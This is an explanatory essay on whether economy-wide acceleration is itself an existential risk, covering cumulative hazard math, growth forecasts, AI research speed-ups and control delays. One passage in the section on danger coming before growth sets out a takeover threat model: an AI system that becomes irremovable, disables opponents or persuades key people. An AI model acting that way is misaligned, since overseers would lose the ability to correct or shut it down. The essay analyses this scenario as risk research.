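# Is a General Speeding-Up of the Economy a Catastrophic Risk in Itself?

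## What does it mean to call acceleration itself a risk?

General acceleration is a rise in the pace of most economic and technological activity at once, rather than in one field. People who study catastrophic risk usually look for a particular danger, such as an engineered virus, a nuclear exchange or an AI system that nobody can control. Some writers argue that the pace itself could be dangerous even if no single invention were decisive, because people and institutions can't correct mistakes quickly enough when change is fast, and because fast change intensifies a competition that nobody can safely quit. Others reply that the world is already dangerous and that going faster shortens the time spent in danger. Still others reply that only the order in which technologies arrive matters.

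Most of the formal work concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody has observed one, so the evidence comes from smaller disasters and near misses.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists measure the pace of an economy by the yearly growth rate of its output. Because growth compounds, the pace is often easier to grasp as a doubling time, the time output takes to double at the current rate. For a yearly growth rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At low rates, this is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

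| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Growth over a four-year term of office | Time to match a century of 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 8% | 100 years |
| 4% | 18 years | 17% | 50 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 46% | 21 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 186% | 7.5 years |

Over a government's four-year term, an economy growing at 2% a year becomes about 8% larger, while one growing at 30% a year nearly triples. At 2%, output grows about sevenfold in a century. At 30%, the same growth takes less than eight years.

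Acceleration means that the growth rate itself rises, so the economy takes less time to double. Steady growth at 2% does not count, although it adds a larger absolute amount every year. The worry about acceleration depends on output and novelty moving together, at least roughly, but output is an imperfect measure of novelty. An economy can double by building more of the same houses and power stations, which creates few new dangers, while a single laboratory can make a terrible discovery that does not appear in the national accounts.

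### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If it stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and a one-in-22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand.

When the hazard rate varies, the calculation needs one more step. Cut the future into very short intervals. The chance of getting through an interval of length dt at hazard rate δ is 1 − δ dt, which for a short interval is almost exactly e^(−δ dt). Surviving them all means multiplying these chances together, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents. That gives the formula used by the economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*:

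S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(t) dt from now onwards

S is the chance that catastrophe never comes. X is the cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over all future time. X can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. An X of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of survival, an X of 1 leaves 37%, and an infinite X leaves none. A constant hazard, however small, adds up to infinity, so lasting survival requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough to keep X finite. If the 0.1% hazard above shrank by a hundredth of itself every year, X would be 0.1 and S would be about 90%.

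A change can raise this year's risk of catastrophe and still lower the cumulative risk if it ends a dangerous period sooner. Showing that fast growth makes the next decade more dangerous is therefore not enough to show that it makes catastrophe more likely overall.

Natural hazards contribute little to the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly one in 8,700 a century. If the total risk is much higher than that, human activity accounts for the difference.

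### State risk and transition risk

Much of this debate relies on a distinction between state risks and transition risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to have originated it in *Superintelligence* (2014), though *State vs. step risk*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, traces some mentions to before the book. A state risk builds up with the time spent in a given condition. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving to a new condition. An example is switching on an AI system whose effects nobody can predict. The danger comes from switching it on, so waiting another year beforehand does not add to it.

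Speed affects state risk and transition risk in opposite ways. In a paper on the effects of faster computing, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that faster development reduces state risk because it leaves less time in risky periods, while transition risk falls when people have longer to prepare (Sandberg, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, 2018). According to the EA Forum entry, there is no general presumption for or against delaying or prolonging a transition, because the right choice depends on the particular risk. Another year of testing before a launch probably helps, for example, but spending another year halfway through a disarmament treaty, with some arsenals gone and others intact, might prolong the most dangerous period.

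People can also trade one kind of risk for the other. In Sandberg's example of disarmament, they accept a greater but temporary danger by making a radical deal in order to end the standing danger of nuclear war.

Whether speeding up reduces the total risk then depends on which kind of risk is larger. Bostrom judged the risk of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of the transition to advanced AI, and partly for that reason he thought faster progress in computer hardware undesirable. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. We see no sign of other civilisations, which suggests that something stops nearly all of them from spreading through space. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, because such an AI would spread visibly. Other dangers, including some that come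 before advanced AI, would then be worse than they look. The objection relies on disputed reasoning about where the obstacle lies, but it shows that any confident ranking of the two risks has weak support.

Nuclear arsenals are human-made, but they pose a state risk, because the total danger grows with every year they stand ready. This undermines the encyclopedia entry's argument that natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be transition risks, and human-made risks are a much larger group, so transitions must carry most of the danger.

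### Three readings of the claim

"Acceleration is a risk" can mean that speed is dangerous directly, that speed worsens other dangers, or that speed brings dangers forward in time.

On one reading, speed directly causes risk, so a society that reaches the same technologies faster runs a greater total risk on the way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in conference slides on their paper, write a hazard rate of this type as the pace of technological development raised to a power ζ (zeta), multiplied by a term for how dangerous the current discoveries are. If the pace doubles and all else stays the same, the hazard rate rises by a factor of 2^ζ, but society crosses the same stretch of technology in half the time, so the total risk of the stretch changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). This total doubles if ζ = 2 and stays the same if ζ = 1. If ζ is between 0 and 1, it falls, even though each year is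 more dangerous than before.

An exponent above 1 means that experiments are riskier when run at the same time than when run one after another. That could happen in virology if ten laboratories had to share only enough trained staff and inspectors for two. Researchers could look for evidence by counting accidents per experiment, or failures per software release, as the volume of activity rises. Long historical series are poor evidence because they also include the effects of learning. Airlines fly far more people than they did in 1970, with fewer deaths per flight, but they had half a century to learn. Cases in which the pace jumped before anyone could learn much are more informative.

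Some results that seem to support this reading do not. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a world run by transformative AI and finds that growth accelerations raise the extinction hazard rate if nobody mitigates the risk. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it depends on how rich the world is and not on how quickly it got there. Doubling the growth rate makes the hazard climb twice as fast each year, but the economy also spends half as long at each level of wealth and so runs half the risk there. Because the hazard in that version never stops climbing, extinction is certain at either speed, though it tends to come sooner with faster growth.

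Speed could be a risk factor, meaning something that makes catastrophes more likely without directly causing them. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* takes this idea from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). War between great powers is a common example. It might well not end humanity, but it would spur weapons programmes and wreck the cooperation needed against pandemics and other threats. Speed could similarly add to risk by leaving less time to notice and handle a danger that would have existed anyway.

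If speed does harm only by exhausting the people who respond to emergencies, this may look the same in an equation as a direct effect, since the hazard rate rises with the pace in both cases. But better warning systems and quicker decisions would then remove the harm without slowing anything down. Evidence for this indirect effect would come from similar emergencies handled under different time limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and wrote afterwards that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is relevant evidence, though it is only one participant's hindsight about one crisis.

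If each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, acceleration changes only the date of that risk. The economist Charles Jones has modelled risky development as Russian roulette. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that pulling the trigger sooner doesn't change the overall chance of catastrophe, as long as the number of pulls stays the same.

Speeding up progress can do harm even if it leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what would happen if all progress came one year earlier. If humanity ends on a fixed calendar date, for instance when the sun burns out, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the much higher quality of the final period. If progress itself brings the end, say through a discovery that inevitably kills everyone soon afterwards, the end also comes a year earlier,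 so people lose a year and gain nothing in exchange. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord argues that both a one-off advance and a lasting speed-up have negative value if they also hasten humanity's end.

Researchers would test this reading by checking whether the risk per step stays constant when steps come faster. They would also need to know what eventually ends humanity to judge whether the change of dates is good or bad. Ord finds both sorts of ending very plausible and does not choose between them.

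### Why a uniform speed-up would change nothing

Sandberg observes that "if everything speeded up equally, there would be no change." People notice time by how things change relative to one another, so "faster" always means faster than something else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that if every historical process had accelerated by the same factor, the same events would have happened in the same order and led to the same outcome.

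The claim that acceleration is dangerous therefore depends on something staying slow, and many things could. People think, learn and argue at about the speed they always have. Elections fall on fixed dates. Vaccine trials have to wait for immune systems to respond, and cargo ships take weeks to cross an ocean. Within research, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, where experiments are slow.

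The paper illustrates the point by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The effect would be the same if technology kept its historical pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The paper concludes that decision-makers would struggle to keep up, but not that faster progress would be worse on balance.

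Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the same condition in mathematical form. Their simplest result, that acceleration cannot raise cumulative risk, holds for a "perfectly balanced acceleration" in everything that determines the hazard rate. They also construct a case in which it fails, where the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1 + t)², that falls over time at the same rate however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2, and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero.

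Acceleration can also reduce the risk from dangers that do not speed up with it. Asteroids strike at the same rate however fast the economy grows, so a civilisation that develops ten times faster meets a tenth as many on the way to any given level of technology. That gain is tiny, but the reasoning extends to larger dangers. If false alarms in nuclear warning systems occur at a fixed rate per year, reaching a safer arrangement sooner means fewer of them in the meantime. This benefit disappears if false alarms multiply with the general level of activity. The case against acceleration therefore depends on dangers speeding up with the economy while corrections remain slow.

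### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for treating acceleration as a risk in its own right runs as follows.

1. **Activity accelerates.** The pace of most economic and technological activity rises at once, and the doubling time shrinks.
2. **Correction does not keep pace.** The people and institutions that notice mistakes, understand them and put them right speed up less than the activity that produces the mistakes.
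3. **Competition rewards the fastest.** Firms and states that give up safety or deliberation for speed gain on those that do not. Sandberg calls such situations "fastest takes all", and how strongly they reward haste depends partly on market structure and institutions, as Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find for the race to build human-level AI.
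4. **Leaving the race becomes costlier as growth rises.** A country that stands still for ten years while its equals grow at 2% ends up facing rivals about 1.2 times its size. At 30% they are nearly 14 times its size.

The first two premises imply a widening speed gap, which is the difference in pace between a process and whatever is meant to govern it. The other two explain why the people involved would not simply slow down once they saw the gap.

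The four premises imply that acceleration raises the chance of existential catastrophe only if two further assumptions hold. First, some of the uncorrected mistakes must be beyond repair, because a society can survive any number of recoverable ones. Second, the added danger per year must outweigh the years saved, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner doubt that it typically does at modest rates of growth. In terms of their exponent ζ, the failure to correct mistakes must push ζ above 1. If it only raises ζ from 0 to 0.5, all four premises can be true and each year can be more dangerous than the last, but acceleration still lowers the overall chance of catastrophe.

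## Is the whole economy speeding up, and how fast could it go?

The case against acceleration assumes that most economic and technological activity is speeding up at once. The latest American figures seem to support this. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). At 4.3% a year, the economy would double in about 16 years.

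But a single quarter is weak evidence. Output rose by 1.1% over the three months, according to Prokerala's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), and the annual rate is what growth would be if that pace lasted a full year. Growth is rarely that steady. In April, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put growth at 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and at 0.5% in the fourth.

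Early growth estimates can also change a lot. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth for the same summer at only 3.4%. A month later the bureau raised the figure by almost a percentage point, partly because it had new data on software prices. Statisticians calculate real investment by dividing firms' spending by prices, so if software turns out to be cheaper than they thought, the same spending counts as more software. Brown also credits the AI building boom. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the centre later helps anyone work faster.

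Output per hour worked is a better test of a general acceleration than total output, which can also grow because people work more hours. In American businesses outside farming, output per hour has risen by about 2% a year on average since the late 1940s. It would have to grow much faster than that for years to show a general acceleration, so one strong quarter isn't enough evidence.

### The pace inside AI research

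Things are changing much faster inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, finish the work its researchers give them with no human help. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

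The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers changed which tasks they delegated over the same months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. Success also varied widely by task. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for inference, the running of finished models.

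None of these figures measures progress itself. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) warned that overall progress would probably lag behind them, since the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, has come closer to measuring progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company therefore made roughly two years of progress on this scale,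 at the earlier rate, in one year. METR's tentative guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Some acceleration seems likely, but whether it amounts to a doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

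A small experiment avoids some of these problems by assigning AI models to people at random. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training models. Those with Anthropic's newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures how much a better model helps with one well-defined job, but not how much sooner a whole research programme would finish.

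Faster AI research could in principle feed on itself, since better models help to build better models still. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a group of economists that includes Trammell, work out when this would happen. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model of given ability takes less computing power to train. Suppose that A rises by 1% while the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same, and let E be the resulting percentage rise in the flow of new algorithmic improvements. Then

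E = a + b × c

Here a is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, b is the effect of better algorithms on model capabilities, and c is the effect of more capable models on the search for better algorithms. If E is above 1, every advance raises the growth rate and the acceleration sustains itself. If E is below 1, growth slows unless somebody adds people or chips. In older industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1 because ideas become harder to find. If a is 0.5, for instance, the loop through the models would have to contribute more than 0.5 for E to exceed 1.

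The group roughly estimates that the acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point of capability on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though the gain has been growing. This is compatible with METR's finding, because research can go twice as fast as before and still need a growing supply of computing power to keep accelerating.

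Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, such as improving the code that trains AI, from the broad ones that matter to most businesses. The loop might take off in narrow capabilities while changing little in shops, hospitals and building sites.

### How a century of progress could fit into a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the effects to spread much further. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Their estimate starts from growth rates as of early 2025.

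| Input | Growth per year | Role in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human research effort | Under 5% | The normal pace, for comparison |
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 4.5 times | Makes models more capable |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3 times | Makes models more capable |
| Improvements added after the main training | 3 times | Left out of the cautious version |
| Efficiency of running a model of given ability | 10 times | Lets the same chips run more copies |
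| Computing power for running models | 2.5 times | Lets companies run more copies |

Each year, companies can run 25 times as many AI researchers as the year before, because efficiency rises tenfold and computing power 2.5-fold. Counting improvements made after the main training would raise the yearly increase to 75 times. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the AIs' research effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. At first this effort is much smaller than the human effort, so its growth adds little to the total. Once the two are equal, the world's total research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

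The estimate assumes that the trends last until AI matches the human research effort and continue for some time afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the trends to reach limits, but think training runs might first grow another 10,000-fold, until power shortages and other obstacles intervene, and algorithms might become another 1,000 times more efficient. Together, these gains come to about a fivefold increase per year over a decade.

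Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, find similar trends in *From AGI to ASI*. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times in hardware, 2.5 times in investment and 3 times in algorithms, and round the result down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. They caution that each factor is uncertain.

If human research effort grows at 4% a year, the next hundred years will supply about 1,260 times as much research as this year. We define a century of progress as what that much research would achieve. The table shows how long AI alone would need to achieve it if AI effort starts level with today's human effort. The right-hand column allows for duplicated work by assuming that twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast.

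| Yearly growth of AI research effort | Time needed if twice the effort gives twice the pace | Time needed if twice the effort gives 1.4 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 25 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 3.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 5 times | 4.7 years | 6.9 years |

Every entry is below ten years, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact growth rate. Diminishing returns don't overturn it either, because human researchers would face the same ones over the century. The argument is weakest where it assumes that progress consists of thinking, since even a billion more researchers couldn't finish a four-year drug trial in a few days.

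### Amdahl's law and weak links

Engineers have a simple formula for this problem, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s while arguing about the limits of parallel computers. Suppose a job takes one hour, and somebody finds a way to do a share f of it s times as fast. That part now takes f/s hours, and the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

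1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows without limit, f/s shrinks to nothing, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f).

| Share speeded up (f) | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A century of technological progress in a decade would be a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, this would require AI to speed up at least 90% of the work involved, measured by the time it takes now. If AI could speed up exactly 90%, it would have to make that part infinitely fast, whereas at 99% it would only have to make it about 11 times as fast. The possible speed-up therefore depends heavily on how much research time is spent waiting for cells to grow, pouring concrete or getting permission.

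Suppose AI lets a software company's programmers write code three times as fast, but coding is only a third of the work of getting a release out. Testing, design and deciding what to build take as long as before, so releases come only about 1.3 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same, but people can redesign jobs. A laboratory that can't speed up an experiment might use simulations to avoid nine experiments out of ten. The law also treats every part of the job as indispensable. Economists have a more general version called the weak-links argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) model production as a collection of tasks that can't easily replace one another. When machines take over some tasks, those become cheap and plentiful. Spending then shifts to whatever is still scarce, and growth comes to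 depend on tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

How tightly the weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Suppose a share f of the economy's work becomes s times as productive, and workers move to wherever they are most useful. In a standard model with σ below 1, output rises by a factor of

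[(1 − f) + f × s^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

with its sign chosen so that a fall in the bracket means a rise in output. At σ = 0, when every task is needed in a fixed proportion, this is Amdahl's law. If 90% of the work becomes unlimited in productivity, output can rise at most 10 times at σ = 0 and at most 100 times at σ = 0.5. From σ = 1 upwards there is no ceiling at all. Economists who use the weak-links argument take σ to be below 1, but a modest difference in its value changes the answer enormously.

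The model also shows why a huge advance in one industry may barely raise national output. If an industry accounts for 2% of the economy's work and its productivity becomes infinite, output rises by only 2% at σ = 0 and 4% at σ = 0.5. In later work with Christopher Tonetti, Charles Jones fits a weak-links model to American data. In their projections, automation speeds up growth, but slowly over decades.

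None of this limits growth permanently. The limit rises as automation spreads, and if AI and robots could do every task, slow human work would no longer hold growth back. Genewein and colleagues add that tasks which still need people would become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. Bottlenecks are the most profitable things in the economy to fix, though some, such as a law that requires a human judge, exist on purpose.

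### What forecasters expect

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They argue that AI's effects will come only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also warn that high benchmark scores are a poor guide to how useful AI is in real jobs.

Their view has some historical support. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, because they put them into buildings laid out for steam engines. Productivity rose once they rebuilt their factories, decades after electricity arrived. AI could spread faster than motors did, since a firm can start using a new model within hours of its release, but changing who does what inside a hospital or a ministry will take longer.

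Those who expect explosive growth, about ten times as fast as today's, think full automation would stop a shortage of workers from limiting growth. At present, a country can build machines faster than it can raise and train workers, so extra machines soon lack people to use them. If AI and robots can do the workers' jobs, factories can produce the workforce too, and the economy can reinvest its output in more of everything production needs. More AI researchers would also mean more ideas. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, find this plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but think high confidence is unjustified. They considered objections including production bottlenecks and regulation, and judged most of them unlikely to settle the matter.

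The two camps therefore disagree less about today's figures than about how soon AI will be able to do nearly 100% of work, and how quickly firms and governments will let it do that work. Nobody can confidently predict how fast AI's abilities will grow. In its September report, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in 2025, saw a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. Genewein and colleagues think effective computing power might grow a thousandfold by the end of this decade without meeting a major obstacle, but that present methods may equally reach their natural limits by then.

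These expectations are about capabilities, and growth could follow much later. A fast-growing economy might also need robots, power stations and mines that a system confined to office work can't supply by itself. On present evidence, explosive growth is a serious possibility for the coming decades, but no current statistic shows that it has begun.

### Could the danger come before the growth?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, thinks people should watch for the point of no return instead of world output. This is the point when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come well before any visible disaster, for example when somebody deploys a system that nobody can later remove.

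Kokotajlo argues that more capable AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but not necessarily through the same capabilities. Raising world output takes machines that are useful in many industries, and then years of adoption. A system might need much less to disable its opponents or persuade the right few people. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to show that the necessary capabilities would arrive together and that the delays afterwards would be about equal. Kokotajlo sees no good reason to expect that, and so thinks the point of no return will quite likely come first.

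The historical example is European colonial conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, along with the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still following roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. For many of the conquered peoples, the decisive change came a century or more before it was visible in the growth rate. Kokotajlo concedes that the analogy is far from perfect and that the argument shows only that either the decisive change or faster growth could come first.

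Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, still expected world output to accelerate first when he and Kokotajlo discussed it. Companies can develop and release AI products much faster than earlier inventions, so a model might have months or years to speed up the economy before a substantially better one replaced it. American output has grown unevenly since late 2025, with no clear break from the past, while AI research has accelerated. This fits Kokotajlo's view somewhat better, but it is far from decisive because Christiano's expectation concerns systems more capable than those now in use.

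If Kokotajlo is right, general acceleration can't be the cause of the catastrophe, because it would come too late. The danger would come from rapid progress in one field while the rest of the economy kept growing at 2% or 3% a year. AI laboratories could still outpace the people who oversee them, so much of the reasoning about slow correction would still apply, but to AI research rather than to the economy. Growth would also be a poor warning sign. A government that planned to act once world output grew at 9% a year, Kokotajlo's example of noticeable acceleration, might act too late.

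## Why would faster change be harder to keep safe?

The case against acceleration depends on the assumption that correction speeds up less than the activity that needs correcting. Sandberg describes one speed gap between fast systems and whatever controls them, and another between fast systems and the people who decide what they are for. An automated delivery network could obey every instruction immediately and still follow last year's priorities because nobody has had time to discuss new ones.

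### How speed gaps do harm

Sometimes events move faster than anyone can respond. In Sandberg's example, an empire can't keep a province if its army takes longer to arrive than the rebels need to dig in. Suppose news of a revolt takes one month to reach the capital and the army takes three months to march to the province. The empire probably wins if the rebels need six months to build defences, but it probably loses the province if they need only two, even though its army is just as strong. The empire can respond faster by giving local governors their own troops, but then a governor may rebel.

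The danger is greater when a disturbance feeds on itself. The expense and effort of acting used to slow such disturbances, and faster communication removes much of both. A bank had days to reassure its customers when a rumour spread by letter, but it may have only hours when one spreads by phone.

A system can also cause harm when each of its parts works properly. When prices fall, each bank may be right to sell its riskiest assets, but if all of them sell, prices fall further. Inspectors who examine the banks one at a time won't find anything wrong. Faster trading can leave too little time for buyers to arrive or for regulators to notice the pattern.

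One part of a system can also change too fast for another to keep up. Sandberg points out that human institutions work in layers that change at different speeds. Constitutions change slowly, laws change faster, and policies, social norms and fashions change faster still. The slow layers can restrain the fast ones only while the people in charge of the slow layers understand what they are supposed to control. Sandberg suggests that a failure of this kind may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators didn't understand the new financial instruments.

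Finally, fast decisions often rest on too little information. Computers can analyse facts faster, but the facts may not arrive any sooner. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for a phone call, and only five between Islamabad and Delhi. In 2013 oil prices jumped after traders mistook an Israeli military Twitter post about the 1973 Yom Kippur War for current news. Checking the post would have taken them too long, and once the price was moving, they could no longer profit by acting on the truth alone.

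Faster change would also make it harder to find faults in time, because some appear only after years of use, however quickly engineers designed the product. If a fault takes five years to show and the maker replaces the product every ten, people find it before the next version comes out. If a new version comes out every year, five more may contain the same fault by then. Testing with more users helps find rare faults, but not those that take time to develop, such as some side effects of drugs.

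These cases show how speed can cause failures, but not how often it does. Sandberg's paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how much the risk rises as change speeds up.

### Corrections that arrive too late

Delay can make a well-meant correction harmful. A boat responds slowly to its rudder, so a beginner keeps the rudder turned until the bow points the right way, and by then the boat is swinging too far. The beginner turns back, again for too long, and the boat weaves from side to side.

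A short equation captures this. Let x(t) be the error at time t, meaning the distance between where a system is and where it should be. The people in charge correct it in proportion to the error as it stood τ (tau) years ago, because their information is that old:

dx/dt = −k × x(t − τ)

Here k is the strength of the correction. If k is 0.2 per year and the latest report shows an error of 10, they reduce the error at a rate of 2 a year.

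The outcome depends only on k times τ. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives the possible outcomes for k = 1, and changing the unit of time extends them to any k. If the product is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the error can fade without overshooting. Between 0.37 and π/2, or about 1.57, the system overshoots and swings back and forth, but the swings shrink over time, while above π/2 they grow.

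The limit of π/2 is the value of kτ at which a swing neither grows nor fades. Such a swing can be written as x = cos(ωt), where ω (omega) sets how fast it goes. The left side of the equation is then −ω sin(ωt), and the right side is −k cos(ωt − ωτ). The two are equal if ω = k and ωτ = π/2, so kτ = π/2. The information is then a quarter of a swing old. When the error has just reached zero, the people in charge are still responding to its peak, so they push the system past the target.

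Now suppose the whole process runs four times as fast, including the effect of each correction, so that k rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

| System | k per year | Delay τ | k × τ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 2 years | 0.4 | The error fades with a tiny overshoot |
| Twice as fast, same delay | 0.4 | 2 years | 0.8 | The system swings, but soon settles |
| Four times as fast, same delay | 0.8 | 2 years | 1.6 | The swings grow |
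| Four times as fast, a quarter of the delay | 0.8 | 6 months | 0.4 | The same as the original, in a quarter of the time |

At a product of 1.6, each swing lasts about eight years and is about 5% larger than the one before. This happens even though people are no more careless and their information is no older. The last row shows the uniform speed-up again, which changes only the time scale.

The people in charge could instead keep the two-year delay and correct more gently. Setting k back to 0.2 would make the fast system stable, but each error would last as long as it used to while everything else moved four times as fast.

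Gentle correction works even less well if errors grow on their own, as an epidemic does. In the standard extension of the model, an uncorrected error grows at a rate a, and no correction strength k can stabilise the system once a times the delay τ reaches 1. If errors grow by 30% a year and information is two years old, the product is 0.6, and a well-chosen k still works. If the growth rate doubles to 60%, the product is 1.2 and no k works. Only a shorter delay or some way of anticipating the error would help.

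### Conditions that change too quickly

A salt marsh can survive a large rise in sea level if the water comes up slowly enough for mud and roots to build up beneath the plants, but it drowns if the same rise happens much faster.

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes rate-induced tipping, in which a system's stable state moves and the system fails to keep up. This differs from the more familiar kind of tipping point, where conditions reach a level at which the stable state disappears, and from a collapse set off by a random shock. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, 2023) explains that the change in conditions need not be large, only faster than some critical rate.

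Ashwin and colleagues give a simple example:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here x is the state of the system, λ (lambda) is an outside condition and μ (mu) is a positive constant. If λ is constant, x settles at −λ − √μ, unless it starts above a threshold at −λ + √μ and grows to infinity. Changing λ moves the resting point and the threshold by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same and no value of λ is dangerous in itself.

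Now let λ rise steadily at rate r, and let y = x + λ be the system's position relative to the moving conditions. Then

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

The system can keep up only if y can stay constant, which requires y² = μ − r. If μ = 1 and r = 0, the system rests at −1 and the threshold is at +1. Raising r to 0.75 moves them to −0.5 and +0.5, which halves the safety margin. They meet when r = 1. If r is greater than 1, y² − μ + r is always positive, so y rises for ever from any starting point.

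The collapse can take a long time to become visible. If r is 1.01, just above the limit, a system that starts at its old resting point takes about 30 units of time to run away, compared with about 2.4 units if r is 2. For most of those 30 units, it barely moves relative to its surroundings, so an observer could easily conclude that it was keeping up. An already disturbed system collapses at a lower rate of change. If it starts at y = 0.5, the critical rate is only 0.75.

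As with the delay, safety depends on how fast conditions change relative to how fast the system responds. If the system responds four times as quickly, it can survive conditions that change four times as quickly.

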